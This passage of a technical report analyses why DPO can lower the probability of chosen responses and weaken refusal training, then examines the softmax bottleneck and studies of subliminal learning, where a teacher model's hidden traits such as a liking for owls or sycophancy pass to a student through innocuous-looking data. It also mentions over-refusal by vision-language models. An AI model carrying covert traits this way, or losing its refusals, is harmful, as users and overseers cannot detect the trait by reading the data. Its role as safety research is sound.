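When training can change the hidden vector, DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

The four-token model from the start of this report shows the effect. The unembedding of "No" is (0, 1) and that of "Never" is (−1, 1). Their difference is (1, 0), which is also the unembedding of "Yes". With the output layer fixed, a step of size 1 in favor of "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector from (2, 1) to (3, 1).

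| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 3 | 0.644 | 0.817 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.111 |
| Maybe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| Never | −1 | −2 | 0.032 | 0.006 |

"No" was about 7 times as likely as "Never" and is now 20 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "No" has lost more than half of its probability, and most of what it lost has gone to "Yes". The two negative answers share the component that makes them negative, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

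Razin and colleagues derive the general rule for a model in which both the hidden vector and the output layer can change. With W_z for the unembedding of token z, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

m − (1 − p_c + p_r) · ⟨W_c, W_r⟩ − Σ_z p_z · ⟨W_z, W_c − W_r⟩

where the angle brackets denote a dot product and the sum runs over all tokens except the chosen and rejected ones. The term m is never negative. It includes the contribution of the output layer, which always helps the chosen token. The second term lowers the chosen token's probability when its unembedding resembles that of the rejected token. The third lowers it when other likely tokens point along the difference between the two. A companion theorem shows that the tokens most aligned with this difference gain the most in log-probability.

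The balance between these terms determines whether the chosen token loses probability. In the four-token example, if the output layer were also trained, at the same rate as the hidden vector, its contribution would outweigh the other terms and "No" would gain probability. Under the theorem, displacement is therefore possible but not guaranteed for every pair.

Measurements of the real unembeddings fit the explanation. For all six combinations in the first table, the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding than along it. For Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", the perpendicular component had length 3.14 and the parallel one 0.16, so the push on the hidden vector was almost perpendicular to the unembedding of "No".

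The theory treats every hidden vector as separately trainable, but in a real network they all depend on shared parameters. It also describes the change at one instant, not the outcome of training. Even so, the main cause it identifies for single tokens lies in the output layer and the hidden vector, and replacing the softmax would remove neither.

### What changes once the responses diverge

The guarantee for a fixed hidden vector holds only for one-token responses. In longer responses, the predictions may no longer cancel once the two texts diverge.

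Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. Take one position in the chosen response, with token c and prediction p, and one in the rejected response, with token r and prediction q. This pair of positions lowers the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to the dot product of the two hidden vectors, multiplied by

(1 if c = r, otherwise 0) − q_c − p_r + Σ_j p_j · q_j

The final sum is large when both predictions concentrate on the same token. Because of squeezing, pushing down a rejected token raises the logit of the most likely token at that position. If the hidden vectors are similar, the shared output layer also raises the logit of this most likely token in the chosen response, which lowers the chosen token's probability.

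In the earlier example, a model continued "The sky is" with "blue" (0.60), "clear" (0.30), "grey" (0.09) or "loud" (0.01). Suppose the chosen response is "grey" and the rejected response repeats "loud" several times, with nearly the same hidden vector and prediction at each position. Per unit of step size, training "grey" up raises its log-probability by 1.28, while training each "loud" down lowers the log-probability of "grey" by 0.36. "Grey" therefore gains if the rejected response contains one "loud" but loses if it contains four, even though the hidden vectors are fixed and only the output layer is training. This shows that the softmax can contribute to displacement in longer responses, although repeating the rejected token under nearly identical conditions is artificial.

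Squeezing probably did not play a large part in the refusal experiment, because the rejected refusals came from the model itself and so probably consisted mostly of likely tokens. Lowering the probability of likely tokens spreads probability across the alternatives, which could still reduce refusals if some of those alternatives begin a compliant response.

The openings of the responses give another reason for doubt. In the pyramid-scheme example, the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals that began with "I". Because the same token follows the same text in both, their gradients at that position cancel completely. Yet the trained model's response began with a subject line for the email, so the change in its first word must have come from other positions or other pairs, through the parameters they share. One sampled response is weak evidence, but the cancellation holds for every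 pair of refusals that open with the same words.

### A score for pairs that are too similar

From the theorem for longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that estimates how much displacement a training pair will cause. They found that over 69 percent of the coefficients were positive on average, so they set all of them to 1. What remains is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If H_c is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen response and H_r the sum over the rejected response,

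CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − |H_c|²

Suppose H_c is (2, 1), so |H_c|² is 5. A rejected response with H_r = (3, 1) scores 7 − 5 = 2, and one with H_r = (−1, 2) scores 0 − 5 = −5. The theory predicts more displacement from the first pair because its score is higher.

They tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by training models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, for every model reported. Training on high-scoring groups made the chosen responses much less likely, and training on low-scoring groups made them more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the dot product of their last hidden vectors.

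CHES depends partly on response length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99 percent of the dot products between hidden vectors on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score by adding more terms. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden vectors instead of summing them. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

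They then compared four ways of training the two chat models to refuse:

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with an added SFT term for the chosen response | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one non-refusal | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
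| DPO on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

In the last row, the models refused more even though the chosen responses became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur without a loss of refusals, so a fall in the probability of the chosen response is a poor guide to safety by itself.

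The responses in the human-labelled pairs came from a range of other models, so they were off-policy, which should make squeezing worse. But the chosen responses still gained probability. This run used a lower learning rate, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a clear contrast between the two responses can matter more than where they came from.

The filtering result can't separate the benefit of choosing distinct pairs from the benefit of training on fewer of them, because the comparison did not include an equally small random sample. Keeping 5 percent of the 370 pairs left about 18, less than one batch of 32. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. The large change in log-probability shows that the filtered run still altered the models considerably.

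Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and separately only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop with non-refusals fits poorly with the idea that probability simply moves from a response to its opposite, because displacement takes probability away from a compliant response and so might be expected to increase refusals. The probability may have gone to other compliant responses. Fine-tuning in general may also easily disturb refusal. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which SFT on apparently harmless data made models less safe. Displacement may therefore be only part of the reason for the drop.

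Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still describe displacement as a critical problem for methods like DPO. They object to filtering out pairs of similar responses because these pairs can contain useful information about which response is better, and propose a different way to learn from them.

### Gradient entanglement

A third account concerns the loss, which depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show how this couples the two. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_r the same for the rejected response. After a small DPO step,

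change for the chosen response ≈ C · (|g_c|² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩)

change for the rejected response ≈ C · (⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − |g_r|²)

where C is a positive number. The dot product appears in both lines, which is why they call the effect gradient entanglement. If the two gradients point in similar directions, raising one response also raises the other, and lowering one lowers the other.

Suppose the dot product is 5, |g_c|² is 4 and |g_r|² is 9. The chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, so both lose probability while the gap grows by 3. If we swap the two squared lengths, the chosen response changes by +4 and the rejected one by +1. The gap again grows by 3, but the rejected response becomes more likely. In safety training this would be a second way to fail, because the rejected response may be the harmful one.

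Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient was larger than the chosen response's, which lowers the probability of both. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also attribute this to the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which DPO tends to drive both probabilities to zero.

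The same reasoning applies to any loss that compares the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, though the weights on the terms differ. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a summarization dataset, both probabilities tended to fall under DPO, while the chosen response's probability kept rising under losses that explicitly reward that response.

To see which tokens cause the entanglement, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen response rose. When both responses ended with the same word, as in "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", it fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for the shared words were closely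 aligned.

A simplified model, in which the chosen and rejected responses differ by one word, explains the pattern. DPO doesn't change the probability of the words before that point, because their gradients cancel. It raises the probability of the chosen word. The words that come later are the same in both responses but follow different text, so DPO makes them more likely in the chosen response and less likely in the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues assume that these later words are more predictable after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Under that assumption, the downward push is stronger than the upward one and carries over to the chosen response.

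Pairs of refusals often have this structure. In the pyramid-scheme example, both ended by asking whether the model could help with something else. DPO could lower the probability of that closing question, and so reduce the log-probability of the whole refusal, without making the model more willing to write the email. This is another reason to measure refusals directly.

The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with the single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, in which the chosen token lost probability. The theory allows both outcomes, since whether the token gains or loses probability depends on the dot product of the gradients, which varies with the model and the tokens. The outcome also depends on when in training it is measured. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took one gradient step on a single pair,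 and the chosen response gained probability as intended. In Gemma-2B, too, "No" had gained 0.82 after the first five steps.

When Kim and colleagues instead took a step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one pair affect another. A further theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that, for one-token answers, a second pair can make the first pair's chosen token less likely even if the two pairs share no tokens. This can happen when the second pair's chosen token is more likely than its rejected one after the first prompt, and the hidden vectors of the two prompts are aligned. The hidden vectors were aligned for all the prompts they checked in the personality dataset.

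The three accounts are compatible. Entanglement gives the condition under which the chosen response loses probability. This condition applies to any output normalization, as long as both responses have nonzero probability and the model is differentiable. The theorems on unembeddings and hidden vectors calculate the dot product in that condition for a softmax model, and squeezing is one contribution to that dot product. A different normalization would change the gradients, and so might change how often the condition holds, but it would not remove the coupling.

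### Refusing too much

Refusal training can also make a model refuse too much. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) concerns models that should decline questions about images when they lack the knowledge to answer. It reports that SFT on refusals often makes such models decline questions they could answer, and that preference optimization can ease the problem by teaching them where their knowledge ends. This kind of refusal differs from declining a dangerous request, but it is still a case where preference optimization corrects a side effect of SFT, using pairs that target the choice between answering and refusing.

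Razin and colleagues' results on SORRY-Bench show how often the models refused unsafe prompts, but not how often they refused safe ones. A higher refusal rate after filtering could therefore partly reflect a model that refuses more prompts of every kind.

### What could exact zeros change?

A sparse output normalization could give a harmful opening a probability of exactly zero, so the model could never produce it at that position, whereas a softmax can only make it rare. But a sparse normalization could also give zero probability to the opening of a refusal.

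If a model has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, sparsemax gives the token with the higher logit a probability of (1 + gap) / 2, where the gap is the difference between the logits. Once the gap reaches 1, that token has all the probability.

| Refusal logit minus compliance logit | Probability of refusal opening, softmax | Same, sparsemax |
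|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| −1.2 | 0.23 | 0 |

If training reduces the gap between the refusal and compliance logits from 4 to 3, the probability of complying rises slightly under softmax and stays at zero under sparsemax. If training moves the gap from 1.2 to −1.2, the probability of refusal falls from 77 to 23 percent under softmax and from 100 percent to zero under sparsemax. Because sparsemax can assign a probability of exactly zero, it would preserve a refusal with a large lead but make a reversal more complete. A model trained with sparsemax would learn logits on a different scale, so these numbers would not apply to it.

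Giving unlikely tokens zero probability would also do little for a model that already prefers to comply. After DPO, Llama complied with about two thirds of the unsafe prompts, so compliance was no longer improbable enough for a sparse normalization to rule out. The zeros would also have to fall on the right tokens at several positions, because compliant answers can begin in many ways, sometimes with the same word as a refusal.

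The refusal experiments described here all used softmax models, so they did not measure what a sparse output would do. They also scored whole responses and did not trace the loss of refusals to the opening tokens. How much effect giving a token zero probability at the start of a response could have depends on how strongly the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses.

On-policy training adds another risk, because the model can't sample a refusal opening whose probability has reached zero. The next round of sampled pairs then contains no refusals that begin that way, so training can't reward them. Under softmax, such refusals remain possible, though they may be too rare to appear in a few hundred samples.

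## Does the softmax bottleneck tie unrelated tokens together during fine-tuning?

In the four-token model, training for "No" over "Never" raised "Yes" because the three unembeddings were related. The model had only two dimensions for four tokens, so some relation of this kind was unavoidable. Real models also have far fewer dimensions than tokens, which limits the distributions they can express. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Some researchers think it lets fine-tuning on one subject change a model's behavior on an unrelated one.

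### The theorem

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, describe language modeling with three matrices:

- A has a row for each context (the text so far) and a column for each token. Its entries are the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities.
- H has a row for each context, which holds the model's hidden vector of d numbers.
- W is the output layer, with a row of d numbers for each token.

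The logits for all contexts are the product of H and the transpose of W. Softmax turns them into the true probabilities only if they equal A, apart from a constant added to each row. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. The product has a rank of at most d, and adding constants to the rows changes a rank by at most one. It follows that

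if d < rank(A) − 1, the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context

no matter how powerful the layers that compute the hidden vectors are.

Suppose a model must name the color of a traffic light after three different contexts:

| Context | red | amber | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars must stop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The light is about to change | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cars may go | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

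The matrix of logarithms has rank 3, so one hidden dimension is too few. With one dimension, the hidden vector is a single number h. If the unembeddings of "red", "amber" and "green" are 1, 0 and −1, their logits are h, 0 and −h. A positive h favors "red", a negative h favors "green", and the probability of "amber" never exceeds one third. Other unembeddings would only change which token has the middle value, and that token can never be more likely than both of the others.

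Two dimensions are enough to give three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the tokens' unembeddings have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A hidden vector of length 1.386 pointing in the same direction as the unembedding of "amber" gives "amber" a logit of 1.386 and the other two tokens logits of −0.693. The exponentials are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and dividing each by their sum, 5, gives the probabilities.

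Nobody knows the true probabilities of real language, so it is a hypothesis that its rank is high enough for the theorem to matter. Yang and colleagues argue that it is, because the right next word depends so much on context. For example, "Korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics, but not in a textbook on American history.

### Remedies that raise the rank

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden vectors for each context, passes each through the same output layer and a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the resulting distributions. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the logits, so the rank can exceed d.

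They tested this on recurrent networks, the standard language models of the time, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 50 words. With 15 softmaxes, test perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and from 42.8 to 37.1 on a corpus of a billion words. Training usually took two to three times as long.

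Using a mixture of softmaxes raised the rank of the predicted log-probabilities on Penn Treebank from 400 to 9,981, out of a possible 10,000. But higher rank alone does not explain the improvement in perplexity, where lower is better. In a comparison without the final tuning stage, a mixture of three softmaxes had a rank of 6,467 and a perplexity of 58.6. A control that averaged the hidden vectors before a single softmax had a rank of only 280 but a perplexity of 57.6. The full mixture of 15 reached 56.0. Better evidence for the bottleneck is that the mixture brought no improvement in models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the limit to apply.

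Two remedies that need less computation apply a nonlinear function to each logit separately. Sigsoftmax multiplies the exponential of each logit by the sigmoid of the same logit, then divides by the sum of these products. Ganea and colleagues (2019) learned an increasing function during training and applied it to every logit before the softmax. Both methods improved on the plain softmax in language modeling, and the learned function did about as well as a mixture of softmaxes with less computation.

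None of these remedies would make "amber" the most likely token in the one-dimensional traffic-light model. Sigsoftmax and the learned function keep the tokens in the order of their logits, as do sparsemax and entmax. In a mixture, every component gives "amber" at most the average probability of "red" and "green", so the weighted total does too. The narrow output layer determines which combinations of logits are possible, and the normalization only converts them into probabilities. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a model can express any distribution.

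### How much does the limit matter?

The softmax bottleneck hardly matters for the most likely token. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to give the top token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Their construction extends the triangle by placing all the unembeddings at different points on a circle. The hidden vector points at the right token's unembedding and is made longer until that token's probability is high enough. They also cite a proof by Basri and Jacobs (2026) that the bottleneck does not limit the probabilities of the several most likely tokens, even when the vocabulary is far larger than the dimension of the hidden vector.

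These proofs choose the unembeddings freely. A trained model has one fixed set for all contexts, and it can make some distributions with several peaks impossible, as Chang and McCallum (2022) showed. Suppose the unembeddings of "king" and "woman" add up to the same vector as those of "queen" and "man". This would happen if the difference between male and female were the same for royalty as for ordinary people. Under softmax, the probabilities then satisfy

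p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

The model can't give "king" and "woman" a probability of 0.5 each. The most it can give each of them is 0.25, with "queen" and "man" also at 0.25. Sparsemax would not help. It subtracts a common threshold from the logits and replaces negative results with zero, so "queen" and "man" together would still have at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together.

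Such a tie among four particular tokens must come from how training arranged their unembeddings, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions a relation of this kind is guaranteed only among 4,098 or more tokens. In theory, some tokens can also never rank first, like "amber" in one dimension, but Grivas and colleagues (2022) found that such tokens are rare in practice.

So the bottleneck mostly restricts the less likely tokens. That could still affect preference optimization, because rejected responses can contain very unlikely tokens.

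### The training signal that the output layer discards

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck harms learning more than it limits what a model can express. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has one entry per token, but the output layer compresses it to d numbers as it passes back to the rest of the network. This compression removes any part of the gradient that no change in the hidden vector could produce.

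In the four-token example, passing the gradient for the target "No" back through the two-dimensional output layer discarded 86 percent of its norm (its length as a vector). A step on the hidden vector still raised "No" nearly as much as a step on the logits, but it moved the logits about twice as far in total, and the largest changes were to "Maybe" and "Never". So losing most of the norm need not stop a model from learning the target, but it can add large changes that a step on the logits would not make.

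In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the part of the gradient that the output layer discarded had 95 to 99 percent of the full gradient's norm. Because the discarded and surviving parts are perpendicular, the surviving part still had 14 to 31 percent of the full norm. The surviving part was noisier for unlikely tokens.

*Copy-Paste Language Models*, a later paper by the same researchers (Godey and Artzi, 2026), adds that a random matrix of the same shape loses about as much of the gradient. With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000, it would lose 98 percent on average. The loss therefore comes mainly from the matrix's shape. Some of it could be avoided, though, because fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture about 70 percent of the gradient in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

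To measure the harm, Godey and Artzi trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the width of the output layer's bottleneck, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference. But 32 dimensions is unrealistically narrow for a model of that size, and the gap shrank at realistic widths. Average benchmark scores were 41.4 with 32 dimensions, 48.9 with 2,048 and 49.4 with 4,096.

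A narrower channel also limits what a model can express, so this comparison can't isolate the effect on learning. Another experiment was designed to isolate it, using an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. A model with 576 dimensions can express this language perfectly for any vocabulary size, but learning still became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, the models failed at every learning rate in the main test.

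The argument also covers alternatives to the usual output layer. Whatever function converts a hidden vector of d numbers into logits, the gradient that comes back has at most d independent directions. Mixtures of softmaxes and learned functions may lose less of the signal, but they can't remove this limit. Neither can a sparse normalization, because although it would change the gradient that enters the output layer, that gradient would still pass through the same matrix. If the matrix behaves like a random one, the expected loss of signal is the same whether the gradient involves ten tokens or all of them.

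### From pretraining to fine-tuning

These experiments concern pretraining, in which a model has to learn nearly everything from the compressed signal. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful features and often needs to change much less. The compression is still there when fine-tuning begins, because the output layer is the same and the loss of gradient norm stayed almost constant throughout training in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. But a slower start in pretraining is weak evidence of how much diversity or calibration a model loses in fine-tuning.

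The copy-paste models offer a partial test. They have a second output path that can copy a token from earlier in the text. This path scores each earlier position instead of each token in the vocabulary. A text usually has far fewer positions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the path preserves more of the gradient, up to 85 percent of its norm early in a text. At 1.7 billion parameters, the copy-paste models reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times as fast. After SFT on the same data, they scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in mathematics, coding and instruction following.

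Two controls link the advantage to the bottleneck. The advantage mostly vanished when Godey and Artzi stopped gradients from flowing back through the copying path. It also vanished in models that read single bytes, which have a vocabulary of 257, smaller than the dimension of the hidden vector. But all the copy-paste models had the copying path from the start of pretraining, so their higher scores after SFT may reflect a better starting model. Godey and Artzi also did not test preference optimization or measure its side effects.

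### Can numbers carry a liking for owls?

The boldest claim about the bottleneck concerns subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than before. If ordinary-looking data can transmit a preference, developers can't make fine-tuning safe just by reading the examples.

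Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, suggest that the softmax bottleneck explains how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for owls from numbers the teacher wrote. A model has too few dimensions to keep all its tokens fully separate, so "owl" might share a direction with a number such as "087". They call such tokens entangled. A teacher model that favors "owl" would then write "087" slightly more often, and training the student to write "087" would make it more likely to say "owl".

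To find candidates, they told Qwen2.5 7B to love an animal, asked for its favorite, and noted which numbers had the highest probabilities. They then told the model to love one of these numbers instead. "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1 to 90 percent, and "087" lifted "owl" from 1 percent into the top five answers. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, and most animals' numbers were unusually common in the corresponding teacher's data. When the teacher could only pick tokens with a probability above 0.05, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60 to about 28 percent.

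These results link the numbers to the animals, but they don't show that the link lies in the output layer. In the prompting test, "23" is part of the input, and the entire network processes it before the model outputs "cat", so the association could arise in any layer. A direct test would compare the unembeddings of the two tokens or change one of them, but Zur and colleagues did neither. Transmission also dropped sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the order of the numbers, which would not follow from an account based on single tokens.

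Strong ties between unrelated tokens must come mostly from what the model learned, not from a shortage of dimensions. Among 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest neighbor of a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### A direct test of the output layer

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, supplied the missing test. He trained a teacher to favor one token, such as "seven", and trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens except that one. The student never had a reason to prefer "seven", but in Pythia-410M the token's probability on new prompts rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5. Madl then intervened in several ways:

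| Change | Probability of the favored token |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| Remove the overlap between its unembedding and those of its nearest neighbors | below 0.001 |
| Remove its overlap with random directions instead | about 0.5 |
| Leave its 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbors out of the loss | 0.33, 0.21, 0.03 |
| Leave out equally many random tokens | 0.49 |
| Freeze the output layer during training | 0.54 |

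The output layer therefore links tokens in this setting, and it can do so without changing during fine-tuning. Editing the unembedding also shortens it, and the shortening alone could lower the probability. Madl addressed this by keeping a trained student fixed and reading its hidden vectors through substitute unembeddings. Substitutes with no overlap produced no leakage.

But the linked tokens were related. The nearest neighbors of "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six", and those of "owl" included "eagle". A shortage of dimensions probably didn't produce the links, either. Pythia-6.9B has four times as many dimensions as Pythia-410M for a similar vocabulary, so its bottleneck is weaker, yet the leakage was just as large. A simpler explanation is that training gives similar unembeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts, whether or not dimensions are scarce.

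Madl also tried number sequences, using a favorite digit as the trait. The digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and removing the overlap with its neighbors brought it down to zero. Here, too, 36 of the 40 nearest neighbors were other numbers. This supports a small effect of the output layer with number data, but the preference was still for a number and was transmitted through other numbers. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main carrier of preferences.

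Madl tested a trait more relevant to alignment by training a teacher to be sycophantic, agreeing with users' false statements. The student still acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's tendency when words of agreement and correction were left out of its loss. This time the transfer depended mainly on the hidden layers, and leaving out the neighboring tokens did not stop it.

### Rival explanations

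*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found a different dependence in the original setup. Most of the transfer disappeared when they left divergence tokens out of the student's training. These are the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how it makes the student like owls. An entangled number could be a divergence token, so the finding narrows Zur's hypothesis without ruling it out.

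Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, pose a more serious problem for it. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The rank of an addition limits how complex it can be. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from a teacher that loved cats, and measured how often its answers contained "cat":

| Rank of the addition | Answers containing "cat" |
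|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.5% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 8 | 39.0% |
| 32 | 12.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |

Preferences for other animals peaked at higher ranks, and full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights, removed the effect. All the LoRA runs kept the same frozen output layer, so its narrowness cannot explain why the preference appears at one rank and disappears at another. The rank-8 student answered "cat" 39 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), but only 2.6 percent of the time without it. Turning on the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, and only in the first half of the layers, recovered the effect. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no subliminal learning, although its output layer is about as narrow relative to its vocabulary as Qwen's.

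The paper's title is broader than the evidence from other kinds of data supports. Madl's student models showed strong transfer without LoRA, but they learned from a teacher's full probabilities rather than from sampled numbers. OpenAI's models showed the most consistent effects in the original experiments, but the company does not publish its fine-tuning method.

Nief and colleagues also varied how they sampled numbers from the teacher. The cat preference transferred best when they always took the teacher's most likely token, so transfer does not require rare numbers in the data. For eagles, more random sampling worked better. Entanglement could still matter for cats if it changed which number was most likely, but the idea that a preference transfers gradually through many unlikely tokens does not fit all animals.

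*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another account, in which the student learns a single direction that shifts its internal activity toward the trait. Madl's measurements also fit this account. In his token experiments, one direction in the hidden vector explained 99.5 percent of the variation in how much the tokens' logits rose, and the output layer determined which tokens that direction favored. If this account is right, the hidden layers produce the shift, and similar unembeddings spread it among related tokens.

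### Subliminal transfer in preference training

Most of these experiments used SFT or a teacher's probabilities, but alignment training also uses comparisons and scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects existing preference pairs by how well they agree with a teacher that has a hidden trait. The teacher influences the training set only through this selection and writes none of the responses.

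*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can transfer through a judge model that only scores the student's own outputs. To a first approximation, a trait transfers if the judge gives higher scores to outputs that become more likely as the student's preference for the trait increases. This condition depends on how the whole network's predictions change together and applies to any output normalization, much like the gradient entanglement behind likelihood displacement. Removing the difference in scores between judges removed the transfer, and a judge with the same preference but built on a different model had no detectable effect.

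The evidence supports the modest claim that fine-tuning can raise the probability of tokens that never appear in the data, and that the output layer can carry this effect between related tokens. The evidence that it links owls to numbers is weak. None of the experiments replaced the softmax. A sparse normalization in the teacher would remove unlikely tokens from the data, much like the sampling threshold that cut the success rate for owls by about half. With a sparse normalization in the student, the logit for "owl" could rise without changing the output probabilities until it was high enough to give the token a nonzero probability. The logits would still be linked, and further training could make the effect visible.

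## What can replace the softmax, and how well have the replacements worked?

Many functions besides the softmax can turn logits into probabilities, and researchers have trained models with several of them. The table shows what the main candidates produce from the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the earlier four-token example.

| Function | Yes (2) | No (1) | Maybe (0) | Never (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
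| Softmax | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Softmax, temperature 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Entmax, α = 1.2 | 0.730 | 0.220 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax (entmax, α = 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escort transform, power 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| q-exponential, q = 2 | 0.357 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.172 |
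| Separate sigmoids | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 |

### Temperature, sparsemax and entmax

The mildest change is to add a temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution and a T above 1 flattens it. Using a fixed temperature during training doesn't change what a model can express, because the output layer can learn logits T times as large.

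Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, picks the probability distribution closest to the logits. If the logits are a point with one coordinate per token, the valid distributions form a flat shape with corners, such as a triangle for three tokens. The closest point in that shape often lies on an edge or a corner, where some probabilities are exactly zero. To find it, sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

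p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0)

The threshold is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here the threshold is 1, so "Yes" gets a probability of 2 − 1 = 1 and the other tokens get 0.

The number of zeros depends on the scale of the logits. At temperature 2, sparsemax gives "Yes" 0.75 and "No" 0.25, and at temperature 8 all four tokens have nonzero probability. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) uses temperature to control sparsity.

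Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced entmax, a family that runs from softmax to sparsemax. For α above 1,

p_i = max((α − 1) · z_i − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 1.5 this means halving the logits, subtracting the threshold and squaring what is left. The halved logits are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the threshold is 0.089. Subtracting it from the first two leaves 0.911 and 0.411, and squaring these gives the probabilities 0.831 and 0.169.

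All of these functions solve the same problem. They choose the probabilities that maximize

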